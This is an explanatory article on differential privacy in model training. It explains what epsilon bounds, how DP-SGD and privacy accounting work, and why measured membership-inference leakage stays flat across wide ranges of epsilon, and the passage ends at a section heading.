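# Why measured privacy leakage stays flat once differential-privacy noise is added, and when epsilon misleads

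## Background: private training and membership inference

A randomised algorithm satisfies differential privacy (DP) if adding or removing one input record changes the probability of any output only by a bounded amount. When the algorithm trains a machine-learning model, the bound limits what anyone holding the model can learn about a single training record. The bound's main parameter is epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

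Developers often also check a private model by attacking it and counting how many training records the attack identifies. That count can stay nearly the same while ε changes enormously. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with two amounts of privacy noise, which gave ε values above 10,000 and above a million. The best of four attacks identified 3.8% of the training records at the lower ε and 4.9% at the higher, each time wrongly flagging 1% of the records that were not in the training set. Without any noise, it identified 15.6%. The smaller amount of noise therefore removed about two thirds of the measured leakage, and the roughly hundredfold change in ε between the two noise levels changed the result by only about one percentage point.

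### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced the definition under the name ε-indistinguishability, for a server that answers statistical queries about a database. The form that machine learning uses today starts from two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, one of which contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

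$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

M(D) is what the algorithm releases after running on D, usually all the trained weights in the case of model training. S can be any set of outputs, such as "all models that are at least 99% confident about this photograph". The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness, with the data held fixed. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much more likely S can be under one dataset than under the other. This limit is about 1.1 times at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. It applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. It must also hold for every pair of neighbours, including datasets that nobody would ever collect.

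Researchers define neighbouring databases differently. Dwork, McSherry and their co-authors compared databases of equal size that differ in one row. Replacing a row amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same algorithm can have a larger ε under their convention than under the add-or-remove convention above.

The simplest private algorithm publishes a count with random noise added. Suppose a hospital releases the number of its patients who smoke in this way. One patient changes the true count by at most 1. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked one) of scale 1/ε, then no published number is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the patient in the database as without, and δ can be zero. Gaussian noise has thinner tails, and the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any fixed limit for outputs far enough from the true count. *Our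 Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ to allow for these unlikely outputs. Private training uses Gaussian noise, so its guarantees include a δ.

That allowance has to be very small. The paper on calibrating noise has an example that shows why, though it used the example to criticize a different measure of privacy. In the example, an algorithm picks one of n rows at random and publishes it in full. Changing a single row affects the output with probability only 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. Practitioners therefore usually set δ below 1/n.

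Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, identifies two properties that any trustworthy privacy measure should have, and DP has both. The first is that no computation on the output weakens the guarantee unless it uses the private data again, so a DP bound covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The second is composition, which means that someone who runs several private algorithms on the same data can calculate a budget for the whole sequence, even if they choose each algorithm based on earlier results. Training a neural network depends heavily on composition because it uses the data thousands of times.

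### DP-SGD and the privacy accountant

Developers normally train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction of weight change that would increase the model's error fastest), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A record influences the model through its own gradient, which can be very large if the record is unusual or mislabelled.

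In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues built on earlier private versions of SGD to develop the form of DP-SGD that is now standard for deep networks.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q, so the batch holds L = qN records on average.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
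4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the gradient of record i and θ for the weights,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

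With C = 4 and σ = 2, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 3 is unchanged. Any one record can now shift the sum by at most 4, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 8. The ratio of that standard deviation to C is σ, the noise multiplier. In the hospital count, a record could change the result by at most 1, but gradients have no natural upper limit, so the algorithm has to impose one by clipping before it can calibrate the noise.

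A small clipping limit C distorts the average direction of the update, and a large one adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. The choice of C does not affect ε, because C scales the largest possible contribution and the noise by the same amount. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on DP-SGD with Laplace noise, explains that standard DP-SGD does its accounting as though C were 1 and scales the noise afterwards.

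A privacy accountant computes a single ε for a whole training run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. None of these inputs describes the records, the model architecture or the attacker. The sampling rate matters because a record leaks nothing in a step that leaves it out, and an observer does not know which steps included it.

The accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and under D′. The loss is random because the output is. The accountant bounds the moments of the loss for one step, adds the bounds over all T steps, and converts the total into an ε at the chosen δ. In the range their main theorem covers, the resulting ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps (about a hundred passes over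 the data), ε ≈ 1.26. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, to 2.55.

The best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same 10,000 steps. Both calculations describe the same training run and model, and the lower ε comes only from a better proof. An accountant's ε is therefore a proven upper limit on the privacy loss, and the true loss can be smaller. Practitioners now often run the calculation backwards. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, fixed a target ε and used a numerical accountant to find the σ that meets it.

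### Membership inference attacks

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought this kind of attack to machine learning. It gives an example of how the answer alone can be harmful. If a model is associated with a disease, knowing that a patient's record helped train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records by commercial services, the paper's attack reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's.

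*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset drawn from some population, then tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a random record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model and draw more samples from the population, and must guess whether the record came from the training set. Unlike the DP definition, the game concerns typical records from a typical dataset.

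Most attacks use a procedure described in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They compute a score for the record, usually from the model's loss on it, and guess "member" if the score passes a threshold. The oldest version, which also takes the least compute, applies one loss threshold to all records. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is evidence of membership. The evidence is weak because a clear photograph of a common object has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

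The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues deals with this by estimating what loss to expect on the particular record being tested. It uses shadow models, an idea from Shokri and colleagues. The attacker trains these models to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls, and so knows which records went into each. The attack works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples from the population, half of them with the target record and half without it.
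2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Query the real target model, and divide the likelihood of its value under the first distribution by the likelihood under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

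Suppose the shadow models give an odd photograph an average confidence score of 6 when they trained on it and 2 when they did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 5 from the target model is then about 55 times as likely if it trained on the photograph as if it did not. Suppose also that an easy photograph has averages of 8.0 and 7.8, with the same standard deviation, and the target model gives it 8. The ratio is then 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. A single loss threshold would rank the easy photograph as more likely to be a member, because the target model is more confident about it.

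The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this design, since it proves that thresholding a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any fixed rate of false alarms. LiRA only approximates that test because it computes the ratio from the model's confidence alone, while the ideal test would use the whole model. LiRA also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments, though they found little benefit beyond 64. Their offline variant trains only models without the target record, so it can do all of its training in advance, with a modest loss of power.

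LiRA remains the usual reference point. Among attacks that only query the model, it is widely regarded as the state of the art when false alarms must be extremely rare, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). Rivals such as RMIA, which judges the record against a reference population, need fewer estimates per record. Brännvall showed that RMIA and LiRA are two ends of one family of likelihood-ratio attacks. RMIA's end, which is simpler, generally did better with 8 shadow models, and LiRA's end with 254.

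### Measuring an attack's success

An attack scores each record and labels those above a threshold as members. Lowering the threshold identifies more members, which raises the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members that the attack labels as members). It also mislabels more non-members, which raises the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members that the attack labels as members).

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and 0.5 is chance. TPR at low FPR depends only on the top of the ranking, where the attacker is most confident. The two measures can give very different results. As an example, two attacks each rank the same ten records, five members (M) and five non-members (N), from most to least suspicious.

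| Attack | Ranking, highest score first | AUC | TPR at 0% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M M N N N M N M N M | 0.52 | 40% | 40% |
| B | N M M M M N M N N N | 0.76 | 0% | 80% |

Suppose two attacks each rank five members and five non-members, giving 25 member/non-member pairs. Attack A ranks the member higher in 13 pairs (AUC 0.52) and attack B in 19 (AUC 0.76). But A identifies two members before making a mistake, while B flags a non-member before it identifies any member. If the records were patients', A would be the more serious breach, even though its AUC is close to chance.

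Real attacks show the same reversal. Carlini and colleagues ran earlier attacks against a CIFAR-10 model and measured accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. The single loss threshold scored 59.4%, and an older attack that makes confident predictions only for outliers scored 53.5%. At an FPR of 0.1% the order flipped, with the loss threshold identifying 0.0% of members and the outlier attack 2.2%. LiRA identified 8.4% at that FPR and had an accuracy of 63.8%. Only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest loss were members, although the loss threshold should be most reliable there. These results are the main reason researchers now report TPR at a low FPR such as 1% or 0.1%, often with AUC beside it.

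Random guessing flags members and non-members at the same rate, so its TPR is 1% at an FPR of 1%. Brännvall's TPRs of 3.8% and 4.9% are both above chance, and the undefended model's 15.6% is well above either.

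## What an epsilon value bounds

Whether the TPRs of 3.8% and 4.9% on Brännvall's two private models are low for such large ε values depends on the highest TPR that each ε permits. That maximum follows from the definition of DP when membership inference is written as a hypothesis test.

### Limits on an attacker's error rates

The attacker sees the trained model and must decide whether the training data was D, with the target record, or D′, without it. Any attack amounts to a set S of models for which the attacker answers "member". If the record was in the data, the model falls in S with a probability equal to the attack's TPR. If it was not, that probability is the FPR. The DP inequality then becomes

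$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta .$$

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can identify at most 2.7% of members. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the general form of this limit for δ = 0. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, apply the version that allows a nonzero δ to trained models.

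A mirror constraint comes from the models outside S, for which the attacker answers "non-member". Their probability is 1 − FPR under D′ and 1 − TPR under D. Because D and D′ can be swapped in the definition, 1 − FPR is at most $e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + \delta$, which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \mathrm{FPR}) .$$

The mirror constraint matters when the attacker tolerates many false alarms. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 50%, the earlier inequality limits the TPR to 136%, which has no effect because a TPR cannot exceed 100%, while the mirror constraint limits it to 82%. Both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so they also hold for an attack on many records and many models, whose TPR and FPR are averages.

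Together they limit accuracy. Suppose that members and non-members are equally likely and δ = 0. Accuracy is then the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and it is highest where the two constraints meet, at an FPR of $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and a TPR of $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The result is

$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

Some algorithms reach this limit exactly. Cyffers gives the example of randomised response, a survey method from 1965 for sensitive yes-or-no questions. The respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads; on tails, a second toss decides the answer. The recorded answer is true 75% of the time. The method has ε = ln 3, about 1.1, for which the formula also gives 75%. Any tighter accuracy limit therefore has to use something about the algorithm besides ε.

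### Limits on what an attacker can believe

The same inequality limits how far a model can change an attacker's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a record is a member after seeing the model equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that model under D divided by its probability under D′. With δ = 0 this ratio never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

$$\text{posterior odds} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{prior odds} .$$

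An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion has prior odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or 96.8%. The table gives these limits for δ = 0. Some organisations choose ε by deciding first what posterior probability they could accept.

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Accuracy limit | TPR limit at 1% FPR | Highest posterior from a 1% prior |
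|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The odds rule covers only what an attacker learns because the target's own record was used. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain this for the 2020 US census, which used DP, in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. They compare the attacker's conclusions with those the attacker would have reached if another record had replaced the target's. Their example is a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone can now infer that a chain smoker born in the 1980s has a high risk of lung cancer. This inference isn't a privacy breach, since the smoker's data was never in the study, and no value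 of ε prevents inferences of this kind.

### Where the limits stop moving

The accuracy limit reaches 99.9% at ε = 7. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) call the theoretical guarantees from that point on "essentially vacuous". At 1% FPR, the TPR limit reaches 99% at an ε of about 4.6, where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is close to 100. Above ε = 8, neither limit can rise by more than about 0.03 percentage points, so both are practically the same at an ε of 8 as at an ε of a million.

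Brännvall's two models, one with ε above 10,000 and the other with ε above a million, both have a TPR limit of effectively 100%. Because the limits are effectively the same, the near-identical attack results don't conflict with the theory.

Testing at a lower FPR helps only a little. At an FPR of 0.01%, an ε of 8 still limits the TPR to 30%, but at ε = 10 the limit is also above 99%. An FPR of 0.01% means one false alarm per 10,000 non-members, so estimating it takes tens of thousands of non-members.

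For many algorithms, though, these limits are much too pessimistic, because they describe the most revealing output an algorithm could produce, which may be rare. Kifer and colleagues show this with repeated randomised response. If a survey asks the same person the same question twice, using fresh coins each time, ε doubles to ln 9 and the odds can change by a factor of 9. They move by that factor in the right direction if both answers are true (probability 9/16) and in the wrong direction if both are false (probability 1/16). If the two answers contradict each other (probability 6/16), the odds don't change.

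After ten repetitions, the bound on the change in odds is a factor of 59,049, but the chance of ten true answers is under 6%. A run of DP-SGD combines thousands of noisy steps, and the chance that nearly all of them favour the attacker is tiny. Calculating what an attacker can achieve therefore requires the whole distribution of outcomes.

### The trade-off curve

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes a privacy guarantee with a curve instead of two numbers. For each FPR, this trade-off curve gives the lowest false-negative rate (the share of members the attack misses, or 1 − TPR) that any attacker can reach. A higher curve means more privacy. An (ε, δ) pair alone corresponds to a curve made of straight lines, given by the two inequalities above, and the true curve of an algorithm with that pair can lie far above it.

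The hospital count of smokers gives a simple case. Suppose the hospital now adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the attacker knows every patient's record except the target's. If the target smokes, including the record raises the count by 1, which is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations. The attacker's problem is then to tell a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw with mean μ = 1.67, where both have variance 1. The best test answers "member" whenever the published number is above some threshold. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, then

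$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \mu\right) .$$

At an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding 1.67 gives −0.66, and Φ(−0.66) is about 25%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same steps give about 8%. The highest accuracy is Φ(μ/2), or about 80%, with the threshold halfway between the two means.

Dong and colleagues also give the exact conversion from μ to ε and δ:

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu) \;-\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\bigl[\,1 - \Phi(\mu/2 + \varepsilon/\mu)\,\bigr] .$$

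With μ = 1.67 and ε = 8, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.00001, so the noisy count is (8, 0.00001)-differentially private. On its own, that pair allows for an attacker with a TPR of 99.97% at 1% FPR and an accuracy of 99.97%. The best possible attacker on the noisy count reaches a TPR of only 25% at 1% FPR and an accuracy of 80%.

### The privacy profile

The formula gives a δ for every ε, so the noisy count satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) guarantees at once. The full list is its privacy profile, and Dong and colleagues proved that the profile and the trade-off curve contain the same information. Each pair yields its own limit on the TPR, and all the limits hold together. These are four pairs from the profile of the same noisy count:

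| ε | δ | TPR limit at 1% FPR from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 61% |
| 2.5 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.00001 | 99.97% |

The pair (2.5, 0.13) gives the tight limit, but no developer would publish it, because a δ of 0.13 on its own would also allow an algorithm that releases the entire dataset in 13% of its runs. A tiny δ rules out such failures but requires an ε so large that the TPR limit at 1% FPR is useless. Kifer and colleagues compare studying a single pair to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail". *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) raises the related objection that any small set of (ε, δ) pairs leaves open a complete privacy compromise that the Gaussian noise itself may rule out.

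δ caps the probability of an output that could occur with the record but never without it, which would prove membership. Gaussian noise can't produce such an output, since it gives every number some probability in both cases. Many people mistake δ for the probability that the ε limit fails, an error Kifer and colleagues point out. For the noisy count, the likelihood ratio exceeds $e^{8}$ with a probability of about 0.000036, more than three times δ.

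Values of ε at different δ are not comparable. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculate that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ gives more privacy than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The corresponding values of μ, where lower means more privacy, are 1.26 and 1.31. Developers usually set δ according to the size of the dataset, so comparisons of ε across papers often have this problem.

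### Gaussian differential privacy

An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP (Gaussian differential privacy) if, at every FPR, telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling apart two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by μ. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, and μ = 3 as basically non-private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%. The table uses the μ values that Gomez and colleagues list for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ and gives the resulting attack limits.

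| ε | μ | Best accuracy | Best TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR that the pair alone permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 68% | 8.0% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 80% | 25% | 99.97% |

The pair alone is a fair guide at ε = 1 and a very poor one at ε = 4 and above.

DP-SGD isn't exactly a Gaussian mechanism, because each step uses a random sample of the records. But Dong and colleagues proved that the combined curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one, much as sums of many random quantities approach a normal distribution. To test the approximation for realistic training, Gomez and colleagues computed the full trade-off curve with a numerical accountant, then found the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never overstates the privacy. As a rule of thumb, with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps,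 this μ overstates the attacker's best possible margin of TPR over FPR by at most two percentage points.

In one example, Gomez and colleagues calculated μ = 1.57 for a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4, reporting ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At 10% FPR, this μ limits any attack to a TPR of 61%, while the reported ε and δ alone would allow more than 99.9%. The conversion formula gives an ε of about 7.4 for this μ at the same δ, so the reported ε was also slightly higher than necessary.

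Calculating μ from a published (ε, δ) pair requires knowing how the algorithm works, because algorithms with the same ε can have quite different curves. Randomised response at ε = 8 returns the true answer 99.97% of the time, and a formula in the same paper gives it a μ of 6.8, about four times that of Gaussian noise with the same ε. A pair with δ above zero does not by itself guarantee any finite μ, because an algorithm that sometimes publishes everything can satisfy it. For DP-SGD, readers can compute the curve and work out the tighter limits if the developer reports the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps alongside ε.

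### The gap that remains

The Gaussian limits also saturate, but at a larger ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit on TPR at 1% FPR reaches 99% at an ε of about 30, compared with 4.6 for the (ε, δ) pair alone. At ε = 10,000, Gaussian noise has a μ of about 137, and two normal distributions that far apart have practically no overlap. The trade-off curve therefore can't explain why the attacks on Brännvall's models found fewer than 5% of the members.

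At more moderate ε, reading the (ε, δ) pair alone explains part of the gap between the pair's limit and the attack's result. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then attacked it with a single loss threshold. At an FPR of 5%, the attack identified 7.8% of members. The pair alone allows an attack to identify more than 99.99%, while Gaussian noise with the same pair (μ = 2.0) allows 64%. The classifier's noise multiplier was only about 1.06, below the range of the rule of thumb, so its true curve may differ somewhat from the Gaussian one. On these figures, reading the pair alone accounts for about 36 of the 92 percentage points in the gap, and the other 56 need a different explanation.

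Attack results can be expressed on the same scale as the guarantee. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) estimate μ from an attack's error rates as Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR), and note that auditors increasingly report μ because it gives tighter results than ε. For the shopping-records classifier, this formula gives a μ of 0.23, while the guarantee permits about 2.0. It gives 0.55 and 0.67 for Brännvall's two private models, and 1.3 for the model trained without noise.

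That last model has no DP guarantee, yet the attack on it did worse than the best possible attack on the noisy hospital count at ε = 8. The attack was already far below its theoretical limit before training added any noise, so most of the remaining gap must come from something other than the noise.

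## What attacks find as epsilon is relaxed

The most direct way to see how measured leakage depends on ε is to train the same model with several amounts of noise and attack each version. Brännvall did this at four noise levels on each of four datasets. The two private CIFAR-10 models described so far were trained at the middle two levels for that dataset.

### Four datasets at four noise levels

The other datasets are CIFAR-100, whose photographs fall into 100 classes instead of 10, and two sets of personal records, Location (places people visited) and Purchase (what they bought). For each dataset and noise level, Brännvall trained a pool of models, each on a random half of the records. The results average 32 rounds, each with a different model as the target and 64 others as shadow models. Every model used a clipping limit of 10, and within a dataset only the noise multiplier σ varied. Training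 with σ = 0 clips gradients but adds no noise, so no finite ε applies to those models.

The four attacks were LiRA, RMIA and two variants of LiRA that give more stable estimates of the spread of each record's scores. The table gives the highest AUC and the highest TPR among the four. Values of ε above 100 are rounded down to a power of ten.

| Dataset | σ | ε | Model accuracy | Best AUC | Best TPR at 1% FPR |
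|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | none | 76.1% | 0.776 | 15.6% |
| | 0.01 | >1,000,000 | 71.6% | 0.678 | 4.9% |
| | 0.1 | >10,000 | 71.2% | 0.645 | 3.8% |
| | 1 | 6.7 | 54.1% | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | none | 40.0% | 0.744 | 9.3% |
| | 0.01 | >1,000,000 | 27.7% | 0.620 | 2.8% |
| | 0.1 | >10,000 | 26.4% | 0.607 | 2.4% |
| | 1 | 6.1 | 9.0% | 0.522 | 1.2% |
| Location | 0 | none | 66.4% | 0.825 | 15.3% |
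| | 0.01 | >100,000 | 64.6% | 0.743 | 8.4% |
| | 0.1 | >1,000 | 55.8% | 0.642 | 3.6% |
| | 1 | 8.9 | 7.1% | 0.535 | 1.5% |
| Purchase | 0 | none | 89.6% | 0.553 | 2.1% |
| | 0.01 | >1,000,000 | 87.3% | 0.550 | 1.7% |
| | 0.1 | >1,000 | 86.4% | 0.541 | 1.6% |
| | 1 | 5.7 | 77.3% | 0.522 | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks are 14.6 percentage points above chance without noise. The smallest amount of noise removes 10.7 of those points, and the next increase removes only 1.1 more. Increasing the noise again, to ε = 6.7, removes 2.5 of the remaining 2.8 points.

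The CIFAR-10 curve is therefore nearly flat between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, and it falls on both sides of that range. The steepest drop is between no noise and σ = 0.01, but the grid has no measurements there, so the drop may happen at an ε far above a million. By the privacy accountant's measure, σ = 0.01 is very little noise, because one record can shift the gradient sum by up to 10, while the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. That noise does add up across all the network's weights.

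On CIFAR-10, the smallest amount of noise lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, the next step lowers it by another 0.4, and the step to ε = 6.7 by another 17.1. A developer who cares only about these attacks would stop at σ = 0.01, where most of the measured leakage has gone and the model still works well, although the formal guarantee is worthless. On CIFAR-100, the same small amount of noise reduces accuracy more, from 40.0% to 27.7%.

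The steepness of the first drop also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the smallest amount of noise removes 73% of the attacks' TPR above chance but only 36% of their AUC above 0.5. AUC falls most at the high-noise end, between σ = 0.1 and σ = 1. A little noise mostly removes the attacker's most confident identifications, but members still tend to rank above non-members.

At σ = 1, the best TPR on every dataset is between 1.2% and 1.5%. Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ as the CIFAR-10 model would allow a TPR of about 21%. Some of these models had little to leak because they had barely learned their task, with accuracies of only 7.1% on Location and 9.0% on CIFAR-100. The Purchase model kept an accuracy of 77.3%, but the attacks had found few of its members even without noise.

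The choice of attack matters more as the signal weakens. Against the CIFAR-10 model at σ = 1, LiRA had a TPR of 1.0%, which is the chance level, and RMIA had 1.3%. RMIA had the highest AUC on one of the four datasets when no noise was added, and on all four at σ = 1. Brännvall attributes this to LiRA's separate estimates for each record, which become unreliable when the signal is weak.

Location's TPR has no flat stretch. It falls from 15.3% to 8.4%, 3.6% and 1.5%, roughly halving at each step. Brännvall set δ to about one divided by the number of training records, so its values imply about 2,500 records for Location and 30,000 for CIFAR-10. The smaller dataset may partly explain the steady fall, but the type of data and the model also differ across the grid, so we can't isolate the cause.

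### Results near chance from ε = 0.1 to 10

Only one noise level in that grid gives an ε that a developer might publish. Other studies have compared several budgets within this lower range, and two of them found no difference between the budgets.

*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) presents an attack of the same name on diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The attack adds noise to the image in question and has the model predict that noise. It then combines how closely the model's implied reconstruction matches the image with the density of similar training images around it. Against a CIFAR-10 diffusion model trained without DP, DIME identified up to 50.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 17.0% for the strongest earlier attack.

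For the test of DP, Do and Alabi trained four models on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, one without DP and the others at ε = 1, 4 and 10. No person had photographs among both the members and the non-members, so an attack could not succeed just by recognising a face. DIME and four earlier attacks gave these results:

| Model | AUC, lowest to highest of five attacks | TPR at 1% FPR, lowest to highest |
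|---|---|---|
| No DP | 75.4–86.9% | 10.2–22.4% |
| ε = 10 | 48.3–52.9% | 0.8–1.4% |
| ε = 4 | 48.1–51.8% | 0.2–1.4% |
| ε = 1 | 50.0–52.1% | 0.4–1.8% |

The highest TPR under DP came at ε = 1, the strictest budget, which suggests that the differences are noise. Do and Alabi agree, saying that all three budgets push the signal below what a test of this size can distinguish. But they also call DP-SGD a "complete defense" against membership inference on diffusion models, which such a test cannot establish.

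This test used δ = 10⁻⁵. At the low end of the range, ε = 1, the Gaussian limit on even the best possible attack is a TPR of only about 2.0% at 1% FPR, so the guarantee requires a result near chance. At the high end, ε = 10, the limit is about 37%, almost twenty times higher, but none of the five attacks found any more leakage there.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They mainly set out to reproduce 11 published techniques for improving private training, but in a side experiment they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 30,000 photographs with three methods: ordinary DP-SGD, a version that averages each record's gradient over several altered copies of the image, and a version that also blends images together. They ran four attacks, including one based on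 LiRA, against each method at ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 8.

All 48 AUC values lie between 0.48 and 0.51, even though the best possible AUC for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from about 0.58 at ε = 1 to 0.88 at ε = 8. In separate runs, the accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD rose from 32.2% at ε = 0.1 to 71.7% at ε = 8, and that of the blending method rose from 32.6% to 78.5%. Relaxing ε let the models learn far more about photographs in general without making individual photographs easier for these attacks to detect.

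Bao and Bindschaedler suggest that even a loose guarantee such as ε = 8 may offer meaningful protection, but they warn that all four attacks only query the model and that stronger attacks might do better. They also don't report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so they could have missed a few confident identifications.

### What saturation describes

Measured leakage is saturated over a range of ε when relaxing ε across that range hardly changes an attack's results. The studies above show this in two ranges. On CIFAR-10, the TPR stays between 4% and 5%, well above chance, when ε is in the thousands or millions. When ε is 10 or below, results stay at chance level.

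The plateau is more surprising than the floor. Attacks on the plateau do find members, so they could have detected a large increase in leakage. On the floor, attacks do no better than chance, and two models that leak different small amounts will produce the same result, so a flat line there is much weaker evidence that leakage is constant.

In both cases, attack results saturate for a particular model, dataset, attack and measure. The true privacy loss may still be growing, and tests with planted records can detect leakage that ordinary attacks miss. The flat range also doesn't extend all the way to training without noise. Extrapolating from the CIFAR-10 plateau would predict a TPR of about 5% at σ = 0, but the actual figure is three times that.

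### Where leakage keeps changing with epsilon

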